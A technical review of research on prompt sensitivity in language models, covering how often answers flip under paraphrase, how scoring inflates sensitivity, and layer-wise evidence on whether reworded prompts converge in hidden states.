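# Whether paraphrased prompts converge in language models' internal representations

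## The question and the tools used to study it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text, the prompt, and predicts how it continues. It can give different answers to the same request when the wording changes. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LLaMA 3.1, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The model correctly answered Wayne Knight when asked which American actor and comedian, known as Newman in *Seinfeld*, also stars in the series *The Exes*. When asked for the name of the American actor who played Newman and appears in *The Exes*, it answered "Jerry Seinfeld co-star".

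When a model answers two paraphrases of a prompt differently, its computations diverge somewhere in the dozens of layers between prompt and answer. The model may form different internal states for the two wordings, or it may form equivalent states and then turn them into different words. The two cases call for different fixes. Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* that a model without the right internal state needs better training or a better architecture, while a model that has the right state needs a repair to whichever component keeps that state from reaching the output.

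### Kinds of rewording

A prompt variant is a version of a prompt that makes the same request in different words or a different layout. A flip is a change in the model's answer between two variants.

A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning. A clear example from *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) is the pair "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", each with an instruction to reply YES or NO. A format change keeps the words but alters layout, delimiters, punctuation or option labels. Venkatesh gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (3 billion parameters) a list with the word "apple" repeated ten times and asked for the count. The model answered 14 when the words were separated by spaces and 10 when they were separated by commas. A framing change keeps the facts but shifts the slant, as when one version of a question about an operation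 gives a survival rate of 90% and the other a death rate of 10%. This is not a strict paraphrase, since the slant can hint at what the asker expects.

Studies mix different kinds of prompt variation. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, built twelve templates that vary the instruction's wording, the option labels and the requested answer format. Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, pair a request for a brief explanation of an MRI result for a junior physician with a medical trainee's request for a walk through the scan. The speaker and the length both differ, so a good reply would differ too. Razavi and colleagues include a pair in which a question about the city where the Blue and White Niles meet is reworded to be about a "geographical location". The model answered the looser version with "Sudan's confluence", which is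 vague but hardly inconsistent.

How much a model's accuracy drops depends heavily on how the prompt is changed. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways. The table gives the largest drop in accuracy within each group of changes, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word damage | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
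|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Paraphrasing the questions lowers performance only slightly, except in GPT-5. The drop may be small partly because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues note that machine rewording can standardise a question and make it easier.

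### How often answers flip

A model's average accuracy can stay steady when questions are reworded, even if many individual answers change, because newly wrong answers offset newly right ones. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore examined individual questions, testing 13 models on two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They used GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases and dropped those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They then dropped any that failed either a language model's check of equivalence or a separate test that each version implies the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filter on 92 to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. Decoding was deterministic, so random sampling cannot explain a changed answer.

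Average accuracy changed by at most 7.3 points, and usually by less than 5. Yet Qwen-3 0.6B gave answers with conflicting labels on 47.55% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For GPT-4.1, the rate ranged from 7.69% on the harder MATH-500 to 29.71% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent, as were models that wrote out long reasoning before answering, but neither group was free of conflicts. Size does not reliably predict sensitivity across model families. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each and found LLaMA 3 70B among the more sensitive.

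Two features of this count make it higher. First, a question with eight or so paraphrases counts as conflicting if a single one disagrees. Faghih and colleagues also report a stricter figure, the share of questions on which the answer to the original wording differs from the majority across paraphrases. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, that figure is 3.09%, compared with 15.05% by the looser count. Second, the factual benchmarks have a separate label for questions the model declines to attempt. Qwen-3 1.7B gives conflicting responses on 47.17% of SimpleQA questions but gets only about 1% of them right, so most of its conflicts must be between a wrong answer and no answer.

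Some models rarely flip in the domain they were built for. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that MedGemma-4B, a medical model that takes images and text, flips on 0.16% of pairs in a standard evaluation set. That was too few to analyse, so the paper's mechanistic work uses pairs chosen because the model flips on them. Findings from these pairs help explain how flips arise but provide little information about ordinary pairs.

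### How much of it is scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity in the literature comes from the way evaluators score answers. On multiple-choice tests the evaluator often does not let the model write an answer at all. It computes the probability that the model assigns to each option and takes the highest (log-likelihood scoring). Scored this way on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2 9B got anywhere from 25% to 90% right across the twelve templates, a standard deviation of 0.28. With a second language model judging its written answers against the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 under the judge, which is impossible with so small a deviation over twelve templates and is probably a slip for 0.017.)

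A controlled experiment also supports this. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 1 billion parameters on the same documents, one in English and one in Spanish translation. On the ARC-Easy benchmark, the English model led by 5.3 points under log-likelihood scoring. When the models wrote out their answers, they scored 33.1 and 33.2. Rewording only the correct option, and keeping whichever version the model found most probable, added about 8 points at that size. This selection can only raise the score, so 8 points is a generous estimate, but Janeiro and colleagues report the same kind of sensitivity in open models of 70 and 120 billion parameters. Their result concerns the wording of the options, so it does not show how a model treats a reworded question.

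Language models used for scoring are themselves somewhat sensitive to how their instructions are worded. Bellibatlu and colleagues had 25 models judge 880 items under two equivalent instructions, then subtracted how often each judge disagreed with itself when the prompt was repeated unchanged. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks, most of all when the judge had to rate a summary's coherence from one to five. The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* had an easier task because it was given the correct answer, and replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely changed the results.

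The data behind the artifact argument pose a harder problem for it. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all twelve templates. Correctness stayed the same across templates for 73% of the questions, so more than a quarter changed between right and wrong with no automatic scorer involved. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 52% stayed the same. Scoring seems to explain most of the variation in some benchmark averages but much less of the change in correctness on individual questions. For research on internal states, the prompt pairs worth studying are those whose written answers really change.

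### Inside the network

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there:

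new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is the running sum at a position, and a hidden state is the value of that sum after a given layer. Routing is the movement of information between positions by attention.

Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the final position has access to the whole prompt. The last-token state is the hidden state at that position. After the last layer, the model rescales this state and multiplies it by the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The read-out is the late computation that turns an internal state into these scores.

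Two paraphrases seldom have the same number of tokens, so researchers usually can't compare their hidden states position by position. Instead, they usually compare the last-token states, or average the hidden states of all tokens in each prompt into one vector (mean pooling) and compare those vectors. Cosine similarity, a·b / (|a| |b|), is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. Euclidean distance, |a − b|, is the length of their difference. Either score can be misleading, for reasons explained later.

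### Probes, the logit lens and patching

A linear probe is a simple classifier, or a regression where the target is a number, that a researcher trains to predict a property from hidden states. If it succeeds on prompts it has not seen, the states contain information about that property in a simple form, though the model may not use it. In the apple-counting experiment, Venkatesh trained a probe at each layer and recovered the number of apples almost perfectly through the early and middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, although the model went on to answer 14. The model could have represented the count and then lost it, or the probe may have relied on prompt length, since prompts with more apples are also longer. There were only thirteen training prompts for repeated words, with 3 to 15 repetitions, and a probe that relied on length could succeed on them even if the model never treated length as a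 count.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the output matrix to the hidden state at an intermediate layer, as if the network stopped there, and shows which token scores highest. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, the top token is 14 at layer 22, 10 at layers 24 and 25, and 14 again from layer 26. The output matrix suits the final layer, so it may miss the same information when earlier layers hold it in a different form. In this model, no number ranks first before layer 22, though the probe can recover one much earlier.

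Activation patching tests whether a hidden state causally affects a model's answer. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from the first run into the same layer of the second, lets the second run continue, and measures how much its answer changes. If the answer switches, the copied state contained something that determines it. A probe can only show that information is present, so a claim about where a flip in the answer originates needs evidence from patching or a similar intervention.

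### What "converge" can mean

In the strictest sense, two prompts converge if they produce identical vectors at some layer. This almost never happens, and a later section covers a proof that distinct prompts get distinct vectors. In a looser sense, two prompts converge if their vectors are closer to each other than to those of unrelated prompts. In the loosest, functional sense, they converge if the rest of the network produces the same answer from both vectors, even if the vectors are far apart.

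Nearness does not guarantee sameness of effect. Suppose x and y are two candidate answers of one token each, with rows w_x and w_y in the output matrix. Leaving the final rescaling aside, the model prefers x when (w_x − w_y)·h is positive, where h is the last-token state after the last layer. Going from wording A to wording B changes this margin by

(w_x − w_y)·(h_B − h_A)

Only the part of the difference that lies along w_x − w_y affects the choice between x and y, however large the rest is. A tiny shift in that direction can flip a close decision. Two runs with identical last-token states halfway through the model could still diverge in later layers, because attention there also draws on the other positions.

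The main views of paraphrase flips differ over which kind of convergence occurs, and at what depth. If the middle layers remove differences in wording, paraphrases should have their most similar representations there, and swapping a middle-layer state from one wording for that of another should not change the answer. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) reports a test of this kind on Llama3-8B-Instruct and on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which also takes images. The test fits a transformation to the change in hidden states when one question about a text or image is replaced with a paraphrase of a second question, then checks how well it fits the states for the second question's original wording. In most layers, the change was largely stable across wordings. The test used three paraphrases per model, all asking for the same simple attribute, such as the emotion in a story.

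If differences in wording persist in the model's representations, distances between paraphrases should stay large or grow with depth, and larger distances should go with more flips. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) uses a first-order approximation to derive an upper limit on how much the log probabilities of the next token can differ between two prompts with the same meaning. The limit is high because models spread such prompts apart internally, so a flip is possible but not guaranteed. The limit also correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

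The remaining view is that the right answer is present but the read-out goes wrong. It predicts that a probe will find the answer in both runs and that the outputs will diverge late. Faghih and colleagues found that models often answer at least one paraphrase correctly after failing on the original. This behavioural support is evidence that the parameters store the answer, but only measurements inside the failed run can show whether its hidden states also contained it.

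## The view that middle layers absorb differences in wording

On this view, a language model's early layers turn the prompt's tokens into a representation of its meaning, the middle layers compute with that representation, and the late layers turn the result back into tokens. The representation in the middle layers depends little on the prompt's wording, so the representations of two paraphrases should start far apart and converge there. A flip would then arise in the early or late layers.

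The main reason to expect middle layers to absorb differences in wording is that it would save capacity. A model has a fixed number of parameters, and if different wordings lead to the same internal state, it can store a fact or skill once and use it for all of them. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that models use their capacity efficiently in this way, by representing inputs with similar meanings near one another.

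Most of the evidence consists of similarity curves. Researchers run a model on two prompts, take one vector from each run after every layer, and plot the cosine similarity against depth. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) notes that studies of layers use different measures, including probes, similarity scores and geometric properties. Even similarity curves vary with the token or pooling method chosen, so comparing the shapes of curves from different studies is safer than comparing their heights.

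### Code that differs only in tokenization

Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TOKDRIFT*, rewrote Java and Python programs using 24 rules that leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Six rules change the naming style of identifiers, for example from sortedLst to sorted_lst. The other eighteen insert a space next to an operator or bracket. A compiler ignores this space, but it changes how a language model's tokenizer splits the code. The tokenizer splits ".factorial" into ".factor" and "ial", but ". factorial" into "." and " factorial". In one of the paper's examples, adding that space corrected a model's wrong translation of a program.

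Across nine models of 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, an average of 9.26% of the affected outputs switched between right and wrong under the naming rules, and 8.29% under the spacing rules. The hidden-state analysis covers only the best of the nine, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and compares states at the last token of each changed stretch of code. Similarity is almost zero at the input layer, rises and levels off in the middle layers under most rules, and drops at the last layer. This pattern is what we would expect if middle layers absorb differences in wording, and the two versions of the code certainly mean the same thing.

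Two spacing rules are exceptions to this pattern. When the rewrite puts a space inside empty parentheses, or between a closing parenthesis and a full stop, similarity stays low in the middle layers too. Li, Deng and Nie say that models are most sensitive to these two rules, but only the first is on their own list of the most disruptive ones. Their counts of GitHub code suggest a different explanation. In Java, "( )" appears about once for every 740 uses of "()", and ") ." about once for every 1,700 uses of ").". These were the rarest of the rewritten forms they counted, so middle layers may absorb only the variations that were common in training. Rarity does not explain all the flips, though, because a space between a full stop and an identifier is fairly common in real code but is still among the most disruptive changes.

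Under the naming rules, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B also switched between right and wrong answers more often when the rewrite changed how an identifier was split into tokens (10.57% of programs, compared with 6.58% of the rest). This fits the idea that early layers have to reassemble words from tokens and sometimes fail.

The middle layers shrink the effect of rewriting a program, but they keep a trace of the formatting even where similarity is high. Li, Deng and Nie subtracted the original program's middle-layer states from those of the rewritten one and plotted the differences in two dimensions. The differences formed separate groups for different rewriting rules.

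### The same question in different languages

Translation is a far more drastic rewording, since it replaces nearly every token while keeping the meaning. In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) gave models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, in English and five other languages, and compared the mean-pooled states at every layer. In Bloom-7.1B, similarity between English and the other languages rises quickly to between 0.97 and 0.99 and stays there through the middle layers. It then falls sharply between layers 24 and 30, to 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi. In Qwen-3-32B, similarity is near 0.99 for Spanish and French from layer 6 to layer 55 and somewhat lower for the other languages. It declines only slightly afterwards.

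Such high values are hard to interpret without a comparison, because hidden states share directions that raise the cosine between any two of them. Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) provide one in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*. They took last-token states from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on three sets of logic problems and one of school mathematics, in five languages. For the same question in two languages, similarity rises to a plateau in the middle layers and then declines. For different questions in the same language, it falls and then rises again. The state therefore depends more on the question and less on the language in the middle layers than in the early or late ones.

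The length of the plateau is weaker evidence of shared processing than it seems. Shao and colleagues also compared each layer's state with the next layer's and found similarities above 95% late in the plateau, for example in layers 23 to 28 of one model, which they call idle. If the states of two paraphrases hardly change from layer to layer, the similarity between them will hardly change either, so the idle layers provide no additional evidence.

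Wu and colleagues ran 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences through versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Baichuan-2 and BLOOM with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each layer, they subtracted the average similarity of non-matching pairs from that of the translations. The difference was largest in the middle layers of all four models. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes an earlier study of multilingual models with a similar result, in which correlations between languages grew until about three-quarters of the way through the network and then declined.

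### Disagreement about the final layers

In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, a study of causal reasoning, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 short causal chains in matching English and Chinese, such as "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", each followed by a question about the final result. They took the hidden state at the last token of the chain in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat (1.8 billion parameters) and kept only pairs that the model answered correctly in both languages. English and Chinese were the most similar pair at most layers, as the view predicts. But similarity was also fairly high in the final layers, where the other studies found a decline.

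| Study | Model | State compared | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Deng and Nie | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Last token of each changed stretch of code | High under most rules | Drop |
| Tamo and colleagues | Bloom-7.1B | Mean of all tokens | High | Sharp drop |
| Tamo and colleagues | Qwen-3-32B | Mean of all tokens | High | Slight drop |
| Shao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B | Last token of the prompt | High | Drop |
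| Wang and colleagues | Qwen1.5-1.8B | Last token of the causal chain | High for English and Chinese | High |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model that reasons successfully ends up with equivalent representations, whatever the surface form. They show no curve for failed pairs, so their data cannot link the high similarity in the last layers to success. Token position is a simpler explanation. At the end of a prompt, the late layers prepare the first word of the answer, which differs between English and Chinese, but at the end of a causal chain the next token is punctuation in both languages, so the two states are less likely to diverge.

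The two models in *LINGUAMAP* fit the explanation that late similarity reflects which tokens come next. Qwen-3-32B, whose similarity hardly falls, tends to continue in English whatever the language of the question. Even when the whole prompt was in one language, only 45% of its MMLU answers were in that language, compared with 68% for Bloom. If this explanation is right, the final drop in similarity between translations doesn't show that paraphrases within one language also separate. Paraphrases with the same correct answer need the same next token, so their states have no such reason to separate. The drop in *TOKDRIFT* is harder to explain this way because both versions are in the same programming language, although unusual spacing may lead a model to predict more unusual spacing.

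Tamo and colleagues also tested whether layers have different roles by training only some of them. When an English instruction preceded a question in another language, Qwen-3-32B used the question's language in just 8.35% of its MMLU answers and got 60.5% of them right. Training only the last two layers raised use of the question's language to 99.6% and accuracy to 74.4%. Training a random selection of layers instead cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 66.6% to 0.13%. The choice of output language seems to depend on the last layers, and a model can get that choice wrong while solving the problem correctly. The paper also cites the unchanged similarity in the middle layers as evidence that the training left shared meaning intact. But that similarity could not have changed, because those layers were frozen and come before the trained ones, so they produce the same states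 for the same prompts.

### Better embeddings from the middle

If middle layers represent meaning with less information about wording, their states should be better for identifying texts with the same meaning. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the states of every layer as embeddings, or vectors that represent whole texts, on 32 English tasks. Some of these tasks are close to paraphrase detection, such as finding duplicate questions and rating how similar two sentences are in meaning. Others involve classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one. The average gains were 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The pattern appeared in Llama 3 and Pythia, which predict text from left to right, in BERT, which uses context from both directions, and in Mamba, which is not a transformer.

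This supports the claim that the last layer is a poor place to look for meaning. It supports the claim that paraphrases converge less strongly, since an embedding does well on these tasks as long as texts with the same meaning are closer to each other than to other texts.

Skean and colleagues also measured how far a model compresses a prompt. For a matrix Z whose rows are the prompt's token vectors, they compute the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of ZZᵀ, divide each by their sum to get proportions pᵢ, and take the entropy:

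S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

S is low when the token vectors lie mostly along a few directions. In Pythia-410M, it dips in the middle layers, and among Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the dip was deeper in the larger ones. The researchers interpret the dip as the removal of redundant detail. But S measures how the token vectors of a single prompt spread out, so two paraphrases could each have a low S and still have representations that are far apart.

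Their invariance tests compare two versions of a prompt that differ by random noise. Software split words and swapped characters, so that "The quick brown fox" became "The quDUk b rown fox". Representations that stay stable under such noise may still shift when the vocabulary or sentence structure changes. The middle layers of Pythia-410M had the lowest values on one of the invariance scores.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

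The most developed version of this view is Wu and colleagues' semantic hub hypothesis. It is named after a theory in neuroscience in which one region of the brain integrates meaning from separate regions for sight, hearing and other senses. Wu and colleagues propose that a language model's intermediate layers contain a similar shared space for different languages, arithmetic, code, images and sound. They claim convergence in the looser sense, meaning that an input should lie closer to its equivalent of another type than to an unrelated input of that other type.

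Another part of the hypothesis is that the model's main training language shapes this space. Wu and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-3 8B as it processed 1,000 Chinese passages from Wikipedia. In early layers, neither the next Chinese token nor its English translation scored above chance. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the English token was more probable than the Chinese one, even though the model's task was to continue in Chinese. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, the intermediate states were closer to Chinese tokens when the input was English. BLOOM, which had a more balanced training set, showed no dominant language in its middle layers, but translations still had similar representations there.

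In one of the tests directly relevant to rewording, the state for "5+3" was more similar to the state for "two plus six" than to the states for expressions with a different value. These two expressions have the same result but share no digits or words.

Two prompts may look similar inside the model because they share words, which is a problem for every comparison of paraphrases. To test for this, Wu and colleagues paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a formal notation that records who sold what to whom. They swapped the two names in the notation, which makes it wrong but leaves the set of words unchanged. The sentence's state was more similar to the correct notation than to the swapped one, except in BLOOM, which did little better than chance. Most of these models therefore represent who did what to whom as well as which words occur.

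Wu and colleagues also intervened in the shared space to test whether the model uses it. In one experiment, they took the difference between Llama-3's hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" at an intermediate layer and added it to the model's states as it continued Spanish or Chinese text. This shifted the sentiment of the continuation in the intended direction, and the English words worked about as well as their Spanish or Chinese equivalents.

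The arithmetic experiment is more demanding because the model has to adjust its later output. Given "4=1+", the model would normally continue with 3. Wu and colleagues added the vector for the English word "two" minus the vector for "three", which should make the model write 2 and then "+1" to keep the equation true. At the most effective vector strengths, this worked on more than 90% of 846 expressions. In code, a vector built from the English words "start" and "end" made Llama-2 write the two-argument form of a Python function instead of the one-argument form in up to 67% of 159 cases.

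These interventions show that directions derived from English affect how the model processes other kinds of input. Because the researchers added a single difference and scaled it up until it worked, the results don't show that the complete state from one wording could replace the state from another. The arithmetic interventions also took place late, at layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3 and layer 30 of 32 in Llama-2, which is closer to the output than to the middle of the network.

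### From sentences to tasks

A prompt usually specifies both a task and some content, and variants can describe the task differently. Researchers can extract a vector from a model's run that represents the task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding this function vector, or task vector, to the model's states on another prompt makes the model perform the task there. If middle layers absorb differences in presentation, the same task should produce the same vector however the prompt conveys it.

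Wu and colleagues mention work by Luo and colleagues, which found that task vectors for images and text align in models that handle both. This extends the hub idea from a prompt's subject to its task. It does not settle whether a written instruction and a set of worked examples produce the same vector, which is the comparison closest to ordinary changes of prompt.

### What translation can show about paraphrase

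Translations are useful evidence because English and Chinese sentences share almost no tokens. If a model represents a sentence and its translation much more similarly than unrelated sentences, shared words cannot be the main reason. A model that can do this across languages can plausibly do it for two English phrasings.

But a paraphrase may change the order in which a sentence presents its information, which a good translation often preserves. Wang and colleagues tested this with reversed chains, such as "Aroma spreads, due to bread toasts, which originates from toaster heats". In the middle layers of Qwen1.5-1.8B, a Chinese chain and its reversed Chinese version were the least similar of the pairs, much less similar than English and Chinese chains in the same order. Reversing the order lowered accuracy from 91% to about 77% in Chinese, but only from 91% to 88.5% in English. Wang and colleagues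 attribute the larger drop in Chinese to the rarity of effect-first sentences in that language, which recalls the rare spacings in *TOKDRIFT*.

Part of the difference in similarity may come from the measurement. The forward chain ends with the aroma spreading and the reversed chain with the toaster heating, so their last tokens belong to different events, whereas the last tokens of the translated pair belong to the same event. The drop in accuracy also does not hold across model sizes, since Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters did at least as well on reversed Chinese chains as on forward ones.

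The comparison with unrelated sentences is also an easy test, because any representation of the general topic would place a question about French geography closer to its translation than to a question about algebra. Flips usually depend on much finer distinctions than topic, and a test on triplets of sentences, described in the next section, gives reason to doubt the curves. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the shared state is useful. Bloom-7.1B has middle-layer similarities of up to 0.99 between languages but solves fewer than 1% of the school mathematics problems.

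Finally, the translation curves average over all pairs or, in Wang and colleagues' case, over pairs with two correct answers. None separates the pairs on which the model's answer flips. The curves can show that a model tends to bring the representations of equivalent inputs closer together, but the answer may flip on the pairs where this fails, or where a small remaining difference is enough to change it.

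## The view that wording persists and differences grow with depth

The opposing view is that a language model carries a prompt's wording through every layer and never reduces two paraphrases to a common representation. Small differences near the input can become large ones by the output. The answer can therefore change without any particular component failing, because the model is processing two different inputs throughout.

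On this view, traces of a prompt's wording persist at every depth, and the differences between paraphrases grow with depth. These claims need separate evidence because traces could persist without growing. Growing differences also might not affect the model's answer. A mathematical proof settles the first claim in its strictest form. The evidence for the second comes mainly from distances between hidden states.

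### Different prompts get different states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that the function from a prompt to its last-token state in a standard transformer language model is injective with probability 1, meaning that distinct prompts get different vectors. The probability is over the random initial values of the model's parameters.

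The proof starts with two prompts, s and s′. Let r(s; θ) be the last-token state after the final layer of a model with parameters θ, and define

D(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|²

The two prompts share a state only where D(θ) = 0. Every operation in the network is real-analytic, meaning a power series describes it around any point, so D is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, so finding one choice of parameters where D is not zero rules out the first case. If the prompts end in different tokens, a network that passes the last token's embedding straight through makes D nonzero. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first mismatched token to the last position. The parameters for which the two prompts share a state therefore form a set with no volume, and a random draw has zero chance of selecting one of them.

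Nikolaou and colleagues show that the chance of a collision remains zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps, because each step can stretch and bend the parameter space but almost nowhere flatten it. The proof assumes step sizes between 0 and 1, smooth activation functions such as GELU, and parameters that can take any real value. Someone could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

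Real models round their numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions directly. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and Python code, and compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token states. They counted any pair less than 0.000001 apart as a collision and found none at any layer. The table gives the smallest distance between any two prompts.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
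|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, rounded to 4 bits | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 1.274 as the last-layer figure for Llama-3.1-8B, the same number it lists here for Mistral-7B, so one of the two may be a copying error. Either value is far above the threshold.)

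In a harder test, the researchers took the ten prompts whose states lay closest to those of other prompts and appended every token in the vocabulary to each one. They compared the results, more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma3-1B, and again found no collisions.

They then used injectivity to reconstruct prompts from a model's hidden states. Their algorithm, SipIt, takes the states at every position of one layer and works from left to right, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the state at that position. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small. The states of a deep layer therefore still determine the prompt's exact wording.

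This result rules out convergence to identical vectors but not the two looser kinds. Two paraphrases could still have states a thousandth of a unit apart, or far apart in a direction that later layers ignore. A model that gave the same answer to every paraphrase would still be injective. The proof applies equally to paraphrases and unrelated prompts, so it cannot show whether a model treats paraphrases as more alike. The collision tests don't show this either, because they compared texts sampled from large datasets rather than deliberate rewordings.

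The smallest distances grow with depth, but two other effects could explain this without the second claim being true. At the first layer, attention has moved information from earlier tokens to the last position only once, so two prompts that end in the same token will have similar states there. Hidden-state vectors also tend to get longer with depth, which increases all distances, as a later section explains.

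### An upper limit on the change in probability

Liu and Chu connect the distance between two prompts' hidden states to the difference in the model's predictions. Let f(h) be the log probability of the correct answer's first token when the hidden state at some layer is h. Prompts A and B, which mean the same thing, have states h_A and h_B at that layer.

The derivation begins with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates f near h_A by a straight line:

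f(h_B) ≈ f(h_A) + g · (h_B − h_A)

Here g is the gradient of f at h_A, a vector that gives the rate at which f changes along each coordinate. The product on the right equals |g| |h_B − h_A| cos φ, where φ is the angle between the gradient and the difference in states. A cosine is never more than 1 in size, so

|f(h_B) − f(h_A)| ≤ |g| · |h_B − h_A|

as long as the straight-line approximation holds. The change in log probability is at most the length of the gradient times the distance between the two states.

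Suppose the gradient has length 0.05 and the states are 70 apart. The log probability of the correct answer can then differ by at most 3.5 between the two wordings. Since e^3.5 is about 33, the answer could have a probability of 0.9 under one wording and less than 0.03 under the other. This worst case requires the difference in states to point exactly along the gradient. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.02, which would reduce the change to 0.07 and lower a probability of 0.9 to 0.84.

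### Distances in eleven small models

Liu and Chu tested 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters each: three each from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5 series, and two from Llama 3.2. They took 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC Challenge, CommonSenseQA, MMLU and OpenBookQA) and put each question into 12 templates. These templates change the instruction and layout around a question but not the question itself. They also used 500 open-ended instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

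In Llama3.2-3B on ARC Challenge, the distance between variants rose from close to 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not enough to compensate, so the upper limit rose too. The limit rose with depth in all 11 models on all four multiple-choice benchmarks. Liu and Chu conclude that language models disperse prompts with the same meaning, and that training therefore has to fit each wording separately.

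However, the appendix shows that in two of the Pythia models and all three GPT-2 models, the distance drops suddenly at certain layers and the gradient jumps at the same layers. A simple change of scale would produce this pattern. If a layer halves the length of every state, all distances halve, and the gradient doubles because each unit of movement now has twice the effect. The product of distance and gradient stays the same, so the upper limit is a better measure than the distance alone.

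Even so, the limit could rise in a model that removes most differences in wording. The formula uses one vector per prompt, apparently the last-token state. Multiple-choice templates often end in the same word, such as "Answer:", so the two prompts' last-token states are almost identical before the first layer. The distance between them can then only grow, as attention brings in what differs at earlier positions. The two predictions depend only on these states at the last layer, so the states must by then contain everything that makes the predictions differ.

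The choice of position also helps explain why the code study by Li, Deng and Nie found a curve of the opposite shape. They compared states at the changed tokens, which have little in common at the input and can only become more alike. In either case, the similarity at the input isn't much evidence of how a model handles meaning.

### Which changes move the states furthest

In another experiment, Liu and Chu made one, two or three edits of the same kind to a prompt. The edits were typing errors, formatting errors (an extra or missing space, a letter in the wrong case, or a stray punctuation mark), or paraphrases, in which GPT-5.4 replaced words with equivalents. In most models and datasets, typing errors moved the hidden states furthest from those of the original prompt, followed by formatting errors and then paraphrases.

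Liu and Chu attribute the ranking to tokenization. A typing error can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, whereas replacing up to three words leaves most tokens unchanged. The results of Romanou and colleagues are consistent with this, since damaged words reduced accuracy more than paraphrases did for all four models in the earlier table. But replacing up to three words is a very mild paraphrase. A rewrite that reorders the sentence might move the states much further, and the ranking doesn't cover that case.

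The paper also compares replacing a token with a synonym to shifting or reordering the template's tokens. The main text reports that shifting and reordering produce the larger distance, but the appendix reports the reverse for every model and dataset. Neither result is therefore usable until someone checks the data.

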